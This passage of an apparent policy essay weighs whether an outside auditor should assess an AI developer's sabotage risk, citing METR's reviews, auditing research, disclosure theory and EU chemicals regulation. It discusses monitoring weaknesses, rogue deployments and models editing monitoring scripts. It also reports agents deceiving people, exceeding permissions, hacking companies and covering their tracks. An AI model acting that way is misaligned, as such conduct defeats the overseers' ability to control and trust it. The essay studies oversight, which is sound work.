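METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the company's report had been its only evidence. It still agreed that the risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a relevant field. Because METR had tested the model itself, it could reject Anthropic's argument and still accept the conclusion. This supports the claim that independent evidence protects an outsider's judgement, but METR used that evidence as a reviewer, without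 writing a full assessment of its own.

On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review. The original covered the report as it stood, and the updated version allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR dropped one significant objection and one minor one from the updated version. The significant objection was to Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, when one of the five it contacted had never directly answered the question. The minor objection was that Anthropic had omitted the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools. METR reached the same overall verdict in both versions and recommends that readers use the original. METR (2026) also published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

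Publishing both versions lets readers see which criticisms disappeared after discussion with the developer. Readers cannot see what METR might have written if Anthropic had not had the right to veto publication. Anthropic used neither the veto nor its right to redact, and it let METR disclose throughout that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. A veto would be just as troubling if METR had been making its own assessment, so it is no reason to prefer either review or assessment.

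When METR announced the 2025 review, it said that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the process. METR also saw an important role for outsiders who make their own assessments, perhaps with different threat models and methods, and has since made one in its Frontier Risk Report. METR has some stake in this idea, since it now publishes a proposal for developers to work with it on assessing loss of control. But an outsider's own assessment would still depend on the developer's good faith, because the outsider needs honest answers from the developer.

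### Auditors who test for themselves

Starting from the evidence may not be enough, because auditors who test a company's controls directly still seem to miss serious weaknesses. Calvin studied 8,648 annual observations of US companies from 2004 to 2013 and found that when auditors reported a material weakness one year, they were more likely to report new ones the next. The new weaknesses were also linked to errors in the earlier year's accounts, which suggests that they had already existed the year before they were reported.

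Calvin then looked at companies that had corrected their published accounts. The auditor had reported a weakness in the relevant area in the same year as the error in only about 4% of cases. Auditors reported one within the next three years in roughly another 30%, and later than that in about two-thirds. Calvin attributes the delay partly to shortages of time and staff, and to standards that let auditors decide whether to test further.

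Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, in *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, found another cause in confidential PCAOB records. Auditors often missed weaknesses because they had not identified which controls they needed to evaluate. An outside assessor of sabotage risk could easily do the same. It might test the monitoring software thoroughly but never learn that the model can also edit the scripts that determine which activity the software checks.

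These studies show that direct testing can leave serious faults undiscovered for years, even in a profession with detailed standards. An auditor can be free of management's influence and still be wrong because it doesn't know the company well enough. The studies do not compare auditors who saw management's assessment first with auditors who did not, so they can't show whether starting from the evidence reduces bias.

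### When there is no assessment to review

If management has written nothing, the auditor has no document to draw it towards management's conclusion, whether it makes the assessment or only reports the refusal. An auditor that only reports the refusal also makes no judgement of the risk that management could influence. The experiments on management's influence therefore give no reason to prefer making the assessment over reporting the refusal. They are a better argument for an independent assessment when the developer has published its own.

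The experiments do matter if the developer later responds to a report of its refusal by writing an assessment. The auditor that checks the assessment will then read management's conclusion before forming its own. An auditor that had already assessed the risk could compare management's conclusion with its own, but it would face the self-review threat discussed earlier.

Management can influence an assessment even without a document. Its staff can tell the auditor in interviews that sabotage is unlikely. It also built the logging system and decided which incidents to record. In the 2025 review, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that claims to have found nothing concerning would be more convincing. An auditor that finds few incidents in the sabotage example won't know whether the model behaves well or the company keeps poor records.

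Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. They can rule out deception that would matter to their findings only at the highest level. The best current practice reaches the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. So for now, an outsider who starts from the evidence relies mostly on evidence the developer has supplied.

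A developer that refuses to assess a risk may also be less helpful than Anthropic was. Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure because its staff investigated further. Managers who have declined to think about sabotage might give a first answer without investigating further, and the auditor would then base its own assessment on any mistake in that answer.

The refusal could bias the auditor against the developer, too. *Mitigating the Effects of Auditors' First Impressions of Client Personnel* (Holderness et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which 124 practising auditors' first impressions of a client's staff significantly influenced their judgements of risk. Supervisors' preferences also affected those judgements and could reduce the bias. An auditor whose first meeting with management ends in a refusal might see sabotage in log entries that it would otherwise consider harmless.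 It would be sensible for someone who did not deal with management to review the interpretation of those entries.

The argument that readers need an estimate withstands these objections better than the claims about bias do. If METR's review of the automated research report had said only that Anthropic's case was inadequate, many readers would have inferred that the model was dangerous. METR prevented this by adding its own view of the risk. Readers of a report that only records a developer's refusal could likewise assume that the developer has something to hide, or that it considered the risk too small to be worth assessing. The auditor's estimate would help them decide between these explanations. But the auditor need not be the one to supply it, since another evaluator could do so, or a regulator could order management to.

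### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

Deciding whether an estimated risk is acceptable also requires a value judgment. Suppose the auditor puts the chance that sabotage by the model contributes to a catastrophe at one in a thousand per year. One assessor might call this low for a new technology, while another might call it far too high because the victims never agreed to bear the risk. The two could agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about what a company may impose on others. An auditor that reports only "low risk" has taken a position on this question without explaining it.

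A reviewer of a developer's risk assessment can partly avoid choosing a standard. METR graded its objections by whether they would change Anthropic's key conclusion, so Anthropic's claim of "very low" risk served as the standard. When the developer has made no claim, the auditor has to find a standard elsewhere.

The assessor also has to choose the threat models. In studying the use of AI inside developers, METR focuses on what a developer's internal incidents reveal about alignment, whether its AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up capability growth. These are sensible questions for the sabotage example, but they reflect METR's view of what is most likely to go wrong. An assessor with a background in computer security might begin by asking whether the model could help an outsider steal the company's secrets.

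The choice of baseline can also change the result. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, which is the risk they add when other companies have similar models, and thezvi welcomed the inclusion of both. A careless developer can look harmless on the marginal measure if its rivals are equally careless. The auditor would have to report both measures or justify using only one.

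When evidence is thin, the result also depends on who bears the burden of proof. METR would not have accepted that the risk from automated research was very low on Anthropic's evidence alone, so it placed the burden on the developer. An assessor who placed it on critics could have accepted the same evidence. If the monitoring records in the sabotage example are incomplete, one assessor could conclude that there is no evidence of sabotage, while another could conclude that it hasn't been ruled out.

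Outside assessors have their own biases in making these choices. People who choose to work on catastrophic risk probably take it more seriously than most, while those who depend on developers for access may be inclined to understate it. Using an outsider therefore removes management's stake in the answer but introduces other biases, which readers may know less about.

Supporters of an outside assessment can reply that the auditor doesn't have to decide how much risk is tolerable, because a statute or the developer's safety framework can set the limit. A statute is the better source, since legislators answer to the people who would bear the risk. However, a law can define the harm it is meant to prevent without setting a maximum acceptable probability, and the auditor would then have to choose one.

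A developer's own safety framework is easier to apply to it, because the developer can hardly object to a standard it published. But relying on the framework gives the developer influence over an assessment that was meant to be independent of it. The developer would have decided how much risk other people must accept, and it had a commercial reason to set a lenient limit.

These replies reduce the auditor's discretion where the threshold is precise, but it must still use its own judgment to choose threat models and decide how to treat missing evidence. The auditor can deal with part of the problem by keeping its estimate separate from any verdict. It would describe each threat, say how likely and how harmful it is, and identify whose threshold it used to judge the result. A board with stricter views could then accept the estimate and reject the threshold. If neither the law nor the framework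 provides a usable threshold, the auditor should give only the estimate. It should also avoid using "low" as the estimate, because readers can't tell whether the word means that the harm is improbable or that the auditor finds it acceptable. A range of probabilities would be clearer, even a very wide one.

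## How far an outside assessor can get

Before an auditor makes an assessment that the developer has declined to make, it needs to know whether it can make a sound one. If it can't, it should report only the refusal, because its estimate would mislead readers. If it can, those who still want it to report only the refusal have to explain why readers should go without the estimate. Most of the evidence on what outside assessors can do comes from METR, which has worked with companies that opened their records to it and has also tested models without any help from their developers.

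### Four companies that opened their records

METR did the assessment for its Frontier Risk Report between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the unedited text in which a model reasons about its task). They also told METR how fast capabilities were improving. METR assessed companies rather than individual models at launch, so that it could repeat the exercise periodically. That approach suits the sabotage example, in which the developer uses its model without launching it.

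METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. These roughly match the capabilities, behaviour and safeguards that a developer would examine in its own assessment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) bases its judgement of means on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

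METR drew its evidence on motive from public reports, its own tests and incidents that companies had privately disclosed to it. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an extreme step to gain long-term power.

According to METR's *Updates*, METR assessed opportunity partly from the companies' descriptions of their monitoring systems, and one of its researchers spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's. The researcher found several, but METR judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit. METR did no comparable test at the other three companies, so it relied more on what they said about their monitoring.

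METR concluded overall that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not hide a large one from an active company investigation or make one hard to shut down. METR says the breadth of its evidence let it publish this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. This is the best evidence that an outsider with good access can reach a useful judgement about a whole company.

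METR's conclusion may not stay useful for long, because METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. That summer, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). These incidents do not refute METR's conclusion, which was about February and March, but a board still relying on it in August would have been using an old estimate.

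The companies had considerable control over the evidence that METR published. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after they commented. METR stated that the report noted every redaction that was important to its conclusions. However, METR decided which redactions were important, and some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

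A company could also withdraw without the public finding out at any time before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. For an auditor facing reluctant management, this ability to withdraw unnoticed is the most serious weakness in the arrangement, because a company that disliked the likely findings could have kept its information out of the report. The auditor in the sabotage example would need a contract that lets it at least disclose that it had started work and that the developer had ended it.

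### One company in greater depth

The next exercise covered one company and a narrower question. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development, and published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

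METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of it came from the use of AI.

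In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An auditor interviewing staff about sabotage would also have to discount their answers, though staff there would be more likely to err by being too reassuring.

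The exercise also gives some idea of what outsiders miss without internal data. The public document for Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could still claim that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before seeing the data. If so, specialists who had followed the company for years had been wrong about an important trend.

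METR still depended on work that Anthropic had already done. The index was Anthropic's own, and the company also supplied estimates of its models' progress, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A developer that had never examined sabotage might have nothing similar to hand over, and an auditor can't recover measurements that nobody took, though it can analyse records that management has ignored.

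The biggest change from the spring was in what METR could publish. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The second reason is serious, because evidence about sabotage or weak monitoring could also be dangerous if misused.

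Anthropic did not use its redactions to change the result. McCandlish said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", and at least one of those it published was unwelcome. Shortly before Anthropic's planned initial public offering, METR found that the company's August public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

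Readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal, and the judgement was difficult. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves, and their view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times during the 11 weeks. Readers could see most of the reasons for METR's conclusions in the spring, but in the autumn METR knew more about the company and could show readers less of what it knew.

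Because of the redactions, a second evaluator could check the auditor's work only with access to the same confidential evidence, which the developer would have to grant. AI researchers and evaluators have urged companies to give several evaluation groups the same access that their own safety employees have, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Outside evaluators could then check each other's work, even if the public could not.

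Anthropic's safety framework also includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the framework and her colleagues' report and thought the company had already crossed that threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against the framework. An outsider could therefore compare the evidence with the developer's threshold before the developer had done so publicly, but the developer would still decide how to respond.

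### Models tested without the developer's help

METR has also evaluated models whose developers took no part in the evaluations. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes three such evaluations from 2025, all of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba: DeepSeek-V3 in February, DeepSeek-R1 in March, and a group of DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models in June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated DeepSeek models too.

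These evaluations were possible because the companies had released the models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. An evaluator can download them, run the model on its own computers and repeat a test as often as it likes. No company can end this access because it dislikes the results, so in this respect an evaluator of an openly released model is freer than METR was at Anthropic.

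METR's evaluations of this kind measure what a model can do on its own. That is only part of a risk assessment, and even that part may need the developer's help. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI systems to review the model's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. It also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An outsider can read the reasoning of an openly released model but can't make the developer answer questions about how it trained the model.

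Training can remove warning signs from a model's reasoning, so for the Frontier Risk Report METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR's later proposal for working with developers includes an analysis of whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. Both the statements and the analysis depend on facts about training that an assessor can't learn from the weights alone.

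Public access leaves out even more when the danger comes from how a company uses a model internally. An outsider who downloads a model can test its behavior, but doesn't know which internal systems it can change, who reviews its work or what the monitoring has caught. The same model could be nearly harmless in one company and dangerous in another that lets it maintain the software that monitors it. In the sabotage example, an evaluator without access could not test the model, because the developer has not released it. The evaluator could test the developer's older public models, but METR's work at Anthropic suggests how far these may lag behind the internal ones. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express.

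Some organisations rate companies without testing their models. SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index from the non-profit Future of Life Institute both rely largely on what companies disclose. These ratings cost much less than an investigation and can cover every major developer at once. In the sabotage example, a rater could compare the developer's framework with its published assessments and notice that an assessment was missing. The rater could not tell whether the company had an unpublished assessment or whether its monitoring worked, and would have to decide how to score a company that withholds information. Such ratings can reveal gaps in what developers publish, but they're a poor basis for estimating the risk from a particular model.

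### Staff, money and security

Good access is of little use to an evaluator without enough people to examine the evidence. METR names more than 30 staff on its website, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Money is therefore not an obvious constraint for METR, though it may be for others. Time is harder to get. METR dates the publication of its Frontier Risk Report to 19 May, about three months after the assessment began, which is close to the roughly 110 days between major model releases that Gomez and colleagues cite. The work at Anthropic took 11 weeks and covered one question at one company.

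If many developers declined to assess their risks, a few small organisations could not fill all the gaps. The range of skills needed also limits outside assessors. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, described by Jefferson Public Radio, call for experts in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health, and for audits that also examine a company's internal incentives. An assessment of sabotage would need fewer specialisms, but it would still need people who understand how models behave, can review large amounts of code and know how to test monitoring, and developers want to hire the same people.

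METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, so it relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, with some money from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It does not accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It would still lose its access and free tokens if companies stopped cooperating.

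Donations are also an uncertain way to fund work that is needed every year at every developer. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool would let organisations that lack METR's donors do the work without depending on any one developer for income, though a developer could still refuse them access.

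Developers can also reasonably ask how an outside evaluator will protect their secrets, because an evaluator that holds the internal records of several frontier developers is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. A developer that wants to refuse access for other reasons can also use security as a respectable excuse.

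### The OpenAI dismissals

An outside assessor depends on individual employees as well as management. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making its models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. KJZZ reported that OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of that incident.

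Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers warned that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak.

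OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also claimed that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter and remained committed to outside evaluators.

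The public statements don't show who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. An employee assigned to help an evaluator may break a confidentiality rule in the process, particularly if the rule's limits are unclear, and a company may enforce such a rule more strictly against a critic. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI had therefore not blocked publication of all such work by then, and in November it named the four assessors for its embedded programme.

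Whichever account is correct, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an outsider. This matters for the sabotage example because the developer's engineers are the people who know how the monitoring really works. If they give only safe answers, the auditor could miss an undocumented weakness. Before the interviews begin, the auditor should agree in writing with management which subjects staff may discuss and that the company will not punish them for answering. If management will not agree, the auditor should give less weight to reassuring interviews and explain why in its report.

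### Dividing the work in the sabotage example

The auditor's access in the example is enough for much of the assessment. The table separates what an outsider could do from public evidence, what the auditor could add with this access, and what the developer would still have to provide.

| Part of the assessment | From public evidence | With the access in the example | Needed from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
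| Ways the model could sabotage the work | General possibilities | Those that fit the systems it can change | Planned new uses |
| What the model can do | A rough guess from older models | Results of the auditor's own tests | Facts about training that could make the tests misleading |
| How the model tends to behave | Incidents involving other models | Evidence from logs and tests | Confirmation that the incident records are complete |
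| Whether the safeguards work | Little, beyond any published description | Results of tests on the monitoring | Unwritten practices and planned changes |
| Level of risk | Almost no basis for an estimate | A dated estimate, probably with a wide range | Answers that would narrow the range |
| Whether to keep using the model | Outside opinion | Advice | The decision |

Most entries in the last column are facts and plans, which management can provide without assessing the risk. A developer that declines to judge how dangerous its model is may still answer written questions about training, permissions and incidents, much as OpenAI did for GPT-5. The auditor should ask for those answers even after management has refused to assess the risk. The auditor could then estimate the present risk itself, and that estimate would be less well informed than a good assessment by the developer but much better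 than none.

If management refuses to answer the questions too, the auditor can check some of the missing facts itself. It could compare the monitoring records with an independent log of the model's actions, if one exists, or ask several engineers the same question separately. Where it can't establish the facts, it has to widen the range of its risk estimate. If that range runs from negligible to alarming, the estimate is of little use to the board, and the auditor should state that it cannot reach a conclusion on the level of risk and list the questions that management would not answer.

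An outside auditor can do least about the developer's plans. The auditor can assess the model with the permissions it has today, but the developer could give it control of more systems the following week. Only management can commit to keeping those permissions as they are, or to reassessing the risk before extending them.

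## What each choice does to the developer's conduct

An auditor's report can change what a developer does next. It can also affect whether the developer assesses its risks at all, because managers who know how auditors treat a missing assessment will take that into account. If refusing leads to a milder result than an honest assessment would, more developers will refuse.

### How to score silence

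When a developer withholds information, an assessor can mark the developer down for it or make a best guess. Buck calls marking down incentive-compatible, because the developer gains nothing by hiding bad news, and a best guess calibrated, because readers can take it as an honest estimate.

Suppose developers' risks are spread evenly from 0, the safest, to 10, the most dangerous. Each developer knows its own risk and can either disclose it truthfully or stay silent. Readers who know nothing about the silent developers assume each is at the average, 5. A developer at 8 looks three points safer than it is if it stays silent, while a developer at 2 would look three points more dangerous, so it discloses. Every developer above 5 gains by staying silent, and the gain increases with its risk.

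Attentive readers will notice that only developers above 5 are silent, and will raise the score for silence to 7.5, the average of that group. Developers between 5 and 7.5 can now get a lower score by disclosing. The average of those still silent rises to 8.75, and readers raise the score again. This continues until the score reaches 10, where no developer gains by staying silent. If silence is always strategic, the best guess and the harshest score are the same number, so the assessor doesn't have to choose between them.

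But developers also keep quiet for other reasons. Their lawyers may be cautious, details of their security might help attackers, or nobody may have got round to publishing anything. Suppose a fifth of developers are silent for reasons unrelated to their risk, so their average is 5. The other four-fifths keep quiet only if their risk is above the score that readers give to silence. Call that score s. The strategic group then makes up 0.8 × (10 − s)/10 of all developers, and its average risk is (10 + s)/2. Readers have the score right when it equals the average risk of everyone who is silent:

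s = (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (10 − s)/10 × (10 + s)/2) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × (10 − s)/10)

The solution is about 6.9. Developers above that level still gain by staying silent, but the worst one now looks about three points safer than it is, instead of five. More generally, if q is the share of developers with an unrelated reason for silence, the score is 10/(1 + √q), and the share of all developers that stay silent is √q.

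| Developers silent for unrelated reasons | Score readers give to silence | All developers that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | None |
| 1% | 9.1 | 10% |
| 5% | 8.2 | 22% |
| 20% | 6.9 | 45% |
| 50% | 5.9 | 71% |

A few developers that keep quiet for innocent reasons make it easier for many others to hide problems by doing the same. When one developer in a hundred has a reason to keep quiet that is unrelated to its risks, nine more also keep quiet because they have something to hide.

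An assessor could still give silent developers the harshest score, 10. That would deter every developer with a choice from staying silent. The only silent ones left would be those with unrelated reasons, whose average risk is 5, so the score would overstate their risk by five points on average.

Google may have been one of these innocent cases when AI Lab Watch rated its security poorly for lack of disclosure. Buck thinks a company can discredit such a score especially easily among employees and others whose private information shows that it is wrong. An assessor that punishes silence can thus lose the trust of some of the people best placed to press the company to improve.

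Scoring disclosure separately partly solves this problem. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) graded seven companies in seven categories, including sharing information about risk. Google DeepMind scored 13% in that category, against 35% for Anthropic and 32% for OpenAI. DeepMind scored only 5% on preparing for extreme security, but that was the highest of the seven. Readers could therefore see that DeepMind was less open than its main rivals without concluding that it was less secure. However, sharing information counted for only 8% of the total, so this category alone gave companies little reason to reveal damaging information.

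Best guesses also depend on the developer's reputation. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a security claim by DeepMind "totally credible" although the company had not justified it, and calls one by xAI "very implausible". Both judgements may be right, but if guesses rest on reputation, a developer that readers already trust gains little by publishing its evidence.

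The auditor in the sabotage example has less need to guess, because it can examine the evidence. If it finds that the risk is 8, it can report 8 even if management has declined to give its own assessment. The dilemma returns only where the evidence has gaps. If nobody can tell whether the monitoring records are complete, the auditor has to decide how suspicious to be. Treating every gap as an accident rewards developers for keeping poor records.

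### Whether readers distrust silence

The prediction that those who stay silent will disclose one after another comes from disclosure theory. Economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, Grossman in a paper on warranties and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Sellers of the best products disclose their quality because buyers would otherwise assume it is average. The next best then have to disclose too, and so on down to the worst. This requires that sellers know their own quality, buyers can trust what sellers disclose, disclosure costs little, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

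Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game. One player held private information and chose whether to disclose it, and another acted on what the first revealed or withheld. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so, contrary to the theory, silence persisted. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players withheld information largely because they expected this lack of scepticism, and their expectations were accurate on average.

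Readers of AI audits will get very little feedback of this kind. If a developer never assesses its sabotage risk, readers may not learn for years, if ever, whether the risk was high. A laboratory game can't settle how regulators or insurers would react, since their work requires suspicion. But members of the public who read that a developer declined to assess a risk may well react too mildly. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". An auditor could help readers in the same way by recording a refusal and explaining what it may mean.

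Disclosure theory also assumes that the silent party knows what it is hiding. Management in the sabotage example has not assessed the risk, so its silence is weaker evidence of danger than a withheld assessment would be. But managers often have suspicions before any assessment, from incidents or worried staff. If readers respond to a finding of refusal as if the risk were 7, managers who suspect that a proper assessment would come out at 9 are better off refusing, while those who expect a 3 have a reason to assess. The prospect of such a finding would then persuade only the developers with the least worrying risks to assess them. To persuade the others, readers would have to treat a refusal as severely as the worst result an assessment could produce, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that.

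If the auditor makes the assessment itself, managers no longer gain by staying unsure, because the auditor will publish the 9 anyway. For the developer's conduct, this is probably the best argument for stepping in. But the developer let the auditor in voluntarily and could refuse access next time because of the published 9, which would leave the auditor guessing about a silent developer again. A finding that the developer refused to assess its risks doesn't depend on what the auditor saw in the logs, so it gives the developer less reason to keep auditors out.

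### Credit ratings without the borrower's cooperation

Companies usually request and pay for their credit ratings, but rating agencies have also long issued unsolicited ratings, often based on public information. These tend to be lower than solicited ratings, and researchers disagree about why.

Weak borrowers may be less likely to ask for a rating. In a model by Zhao, Moreira and Wang, firms whose performance is declining avoid requesting one, and the agency treats the missing request as a sign of high credit risk. In their data, unsolicited ratings were lower than solicited ones even after they controlled for the firms' fundamentals. If this explanation is right, a low unsolicited rating is a fair inference from the firm's silence, much like the score of 6.9.

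Agencies may also rate cautiously when they know little about a borrower. Critics make the more serious charge that agencies use low ratings to pressure borrowers into paying for the full service. *Solicited versus unsolicited ratings* (Gibert, 2019) considers another explanation, self-selection by borrowers. It notes that unsolicited ratings have been lower on average among Asian companies and among financial firms outside the United States.

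Default rates can help test these explanations. If unsolicited ratings are accurate, borrowers that receive them should default about as often as borrowers with the same solicited rating. If they default less often, the agency was probably too harsh. In *Rating opaque borrowers*, Bannier, Behr and Güttler (2010) examined defaults outside the United States from 1996 to 2006. They found strong evidence that the agency's caution was an important reason for banks' low ratings. They found that caution may also have played a part for industrial firms, but could not rule out self-selection. They had too little data on insurers to say much.

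Even the result for banks does not prove that the unsolicited ratings were the inaccurate ones. If agencies inflated the ratings that banks paid for, as they did with the packages of loans that Scholl describes, an accurate unsolicited rating would look harsh by comparison.

Nobody can run a test like this for catastrophic AI risk, because there is no record of catastrophes to compare with the scores. An auditor that marked down silent developers could never show that it had been right on average. If it also sold assessments, its low scores for developers that did not buy them would look like a sales technique. The auditor in the sabotage example already holds the evidence it needs, so it has no reason to lower the rating for missing evidence, and it can report the refusal separately.

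### Cost and ownership

The main objection to stepping in is that the auditor spares management the staff time an assessment takes and the discomfort of a written record that the company knew about a danger. The people who run the risk also don't work through the reasoning themselves, which makes them less likely to act on it. If management expects the auditor to do the work, it can cut the staff who would otherwise have done it. When the auditor's report arrives, there may be nobody at the company who understands it well enough to use it.

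A developer that leaves the assessment to an outside auditor saves less than it might seem, because an auditor that accepts payment can charge for the extra work. Management also gives up control of the assessment. Anthropic could leave cyber risks out of the main threat models in its own report, but a developer that waits for an outsider's assessment can't make that choice. Some managers would mind losing this control more than spending the staff time.

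Ownership is harder to judge from the AI industry alone, because outsiders have seldom assessed risks that a developer declined to assess itself. Regulators and engineers in other fields have more experience of what happens when an organisation leaves its risk assessment to somebody else.

### EU chemicals policy

Until 2007, EU law treated chemicals differently depending on when they came onto the market. A substance introduced after September 1981 needed testing and a risk assessment before a company could sell more than a small quantity. Older substances, which made up more than 99% of the total volume on sale, did not face the same testing requirements, and public authorities, not manufacturers, were responsible for assessing their risks.

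The authorities made slow progress. According to the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), companies were selling an estimated 30,000 of the older substances in volumes above one tonne, and authorities had chosen about 140 for a full assessment. Only about 70 of the substances chosen since 1993 had final reports, according to EUbusiness' *REACH EU chemicals policy Q&A*. Authorities could demand further tests only after proving that a substance might present a serious risk, which was almost impossible without test results. Companies therefore had little reason to find out more about their own products. The Commission concluded that the law had made the wrong people responsible for assessing substances, and proposed making industry responsible instead.

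The result was REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation and authorisation of chemicals. It requires companies to gather data on their substances and show that they can use them safely. This history is weaker evidence for leaving risk assessment to the developer than it first seems, because the authorities had problems that the auditor in the sabotage example does not share. They faced tens of thousands of substances, whereas only a few companies build frontier models. They also struggled to get data, while the auditor already has the model and the logs. In addition, the old law required comprehensive assessments instead of ones targeted at particular uses (European Commission, *REACH in brief*, 2007), which would have slowed any assessor.

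Companies also did much of the work badly once they became responsible for it. German authorities examined 1,814 dossiers from the first registration period in 2010. The German Environment Agency's *Chemicals regulation REACH* reports that 58% failed at least one of the seven requirements checked, and 27% failed two or more. Later results were better but still poor. The Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* reports that, among chemicals made in the largest volumes, 31% were compliant, 32% were not, and more than a third were in neither group. Companies faced little risk of being checked. Germany's risk assessment institute, the BfR, points out that the law obliged the European Chemicals Agency to check only 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band.

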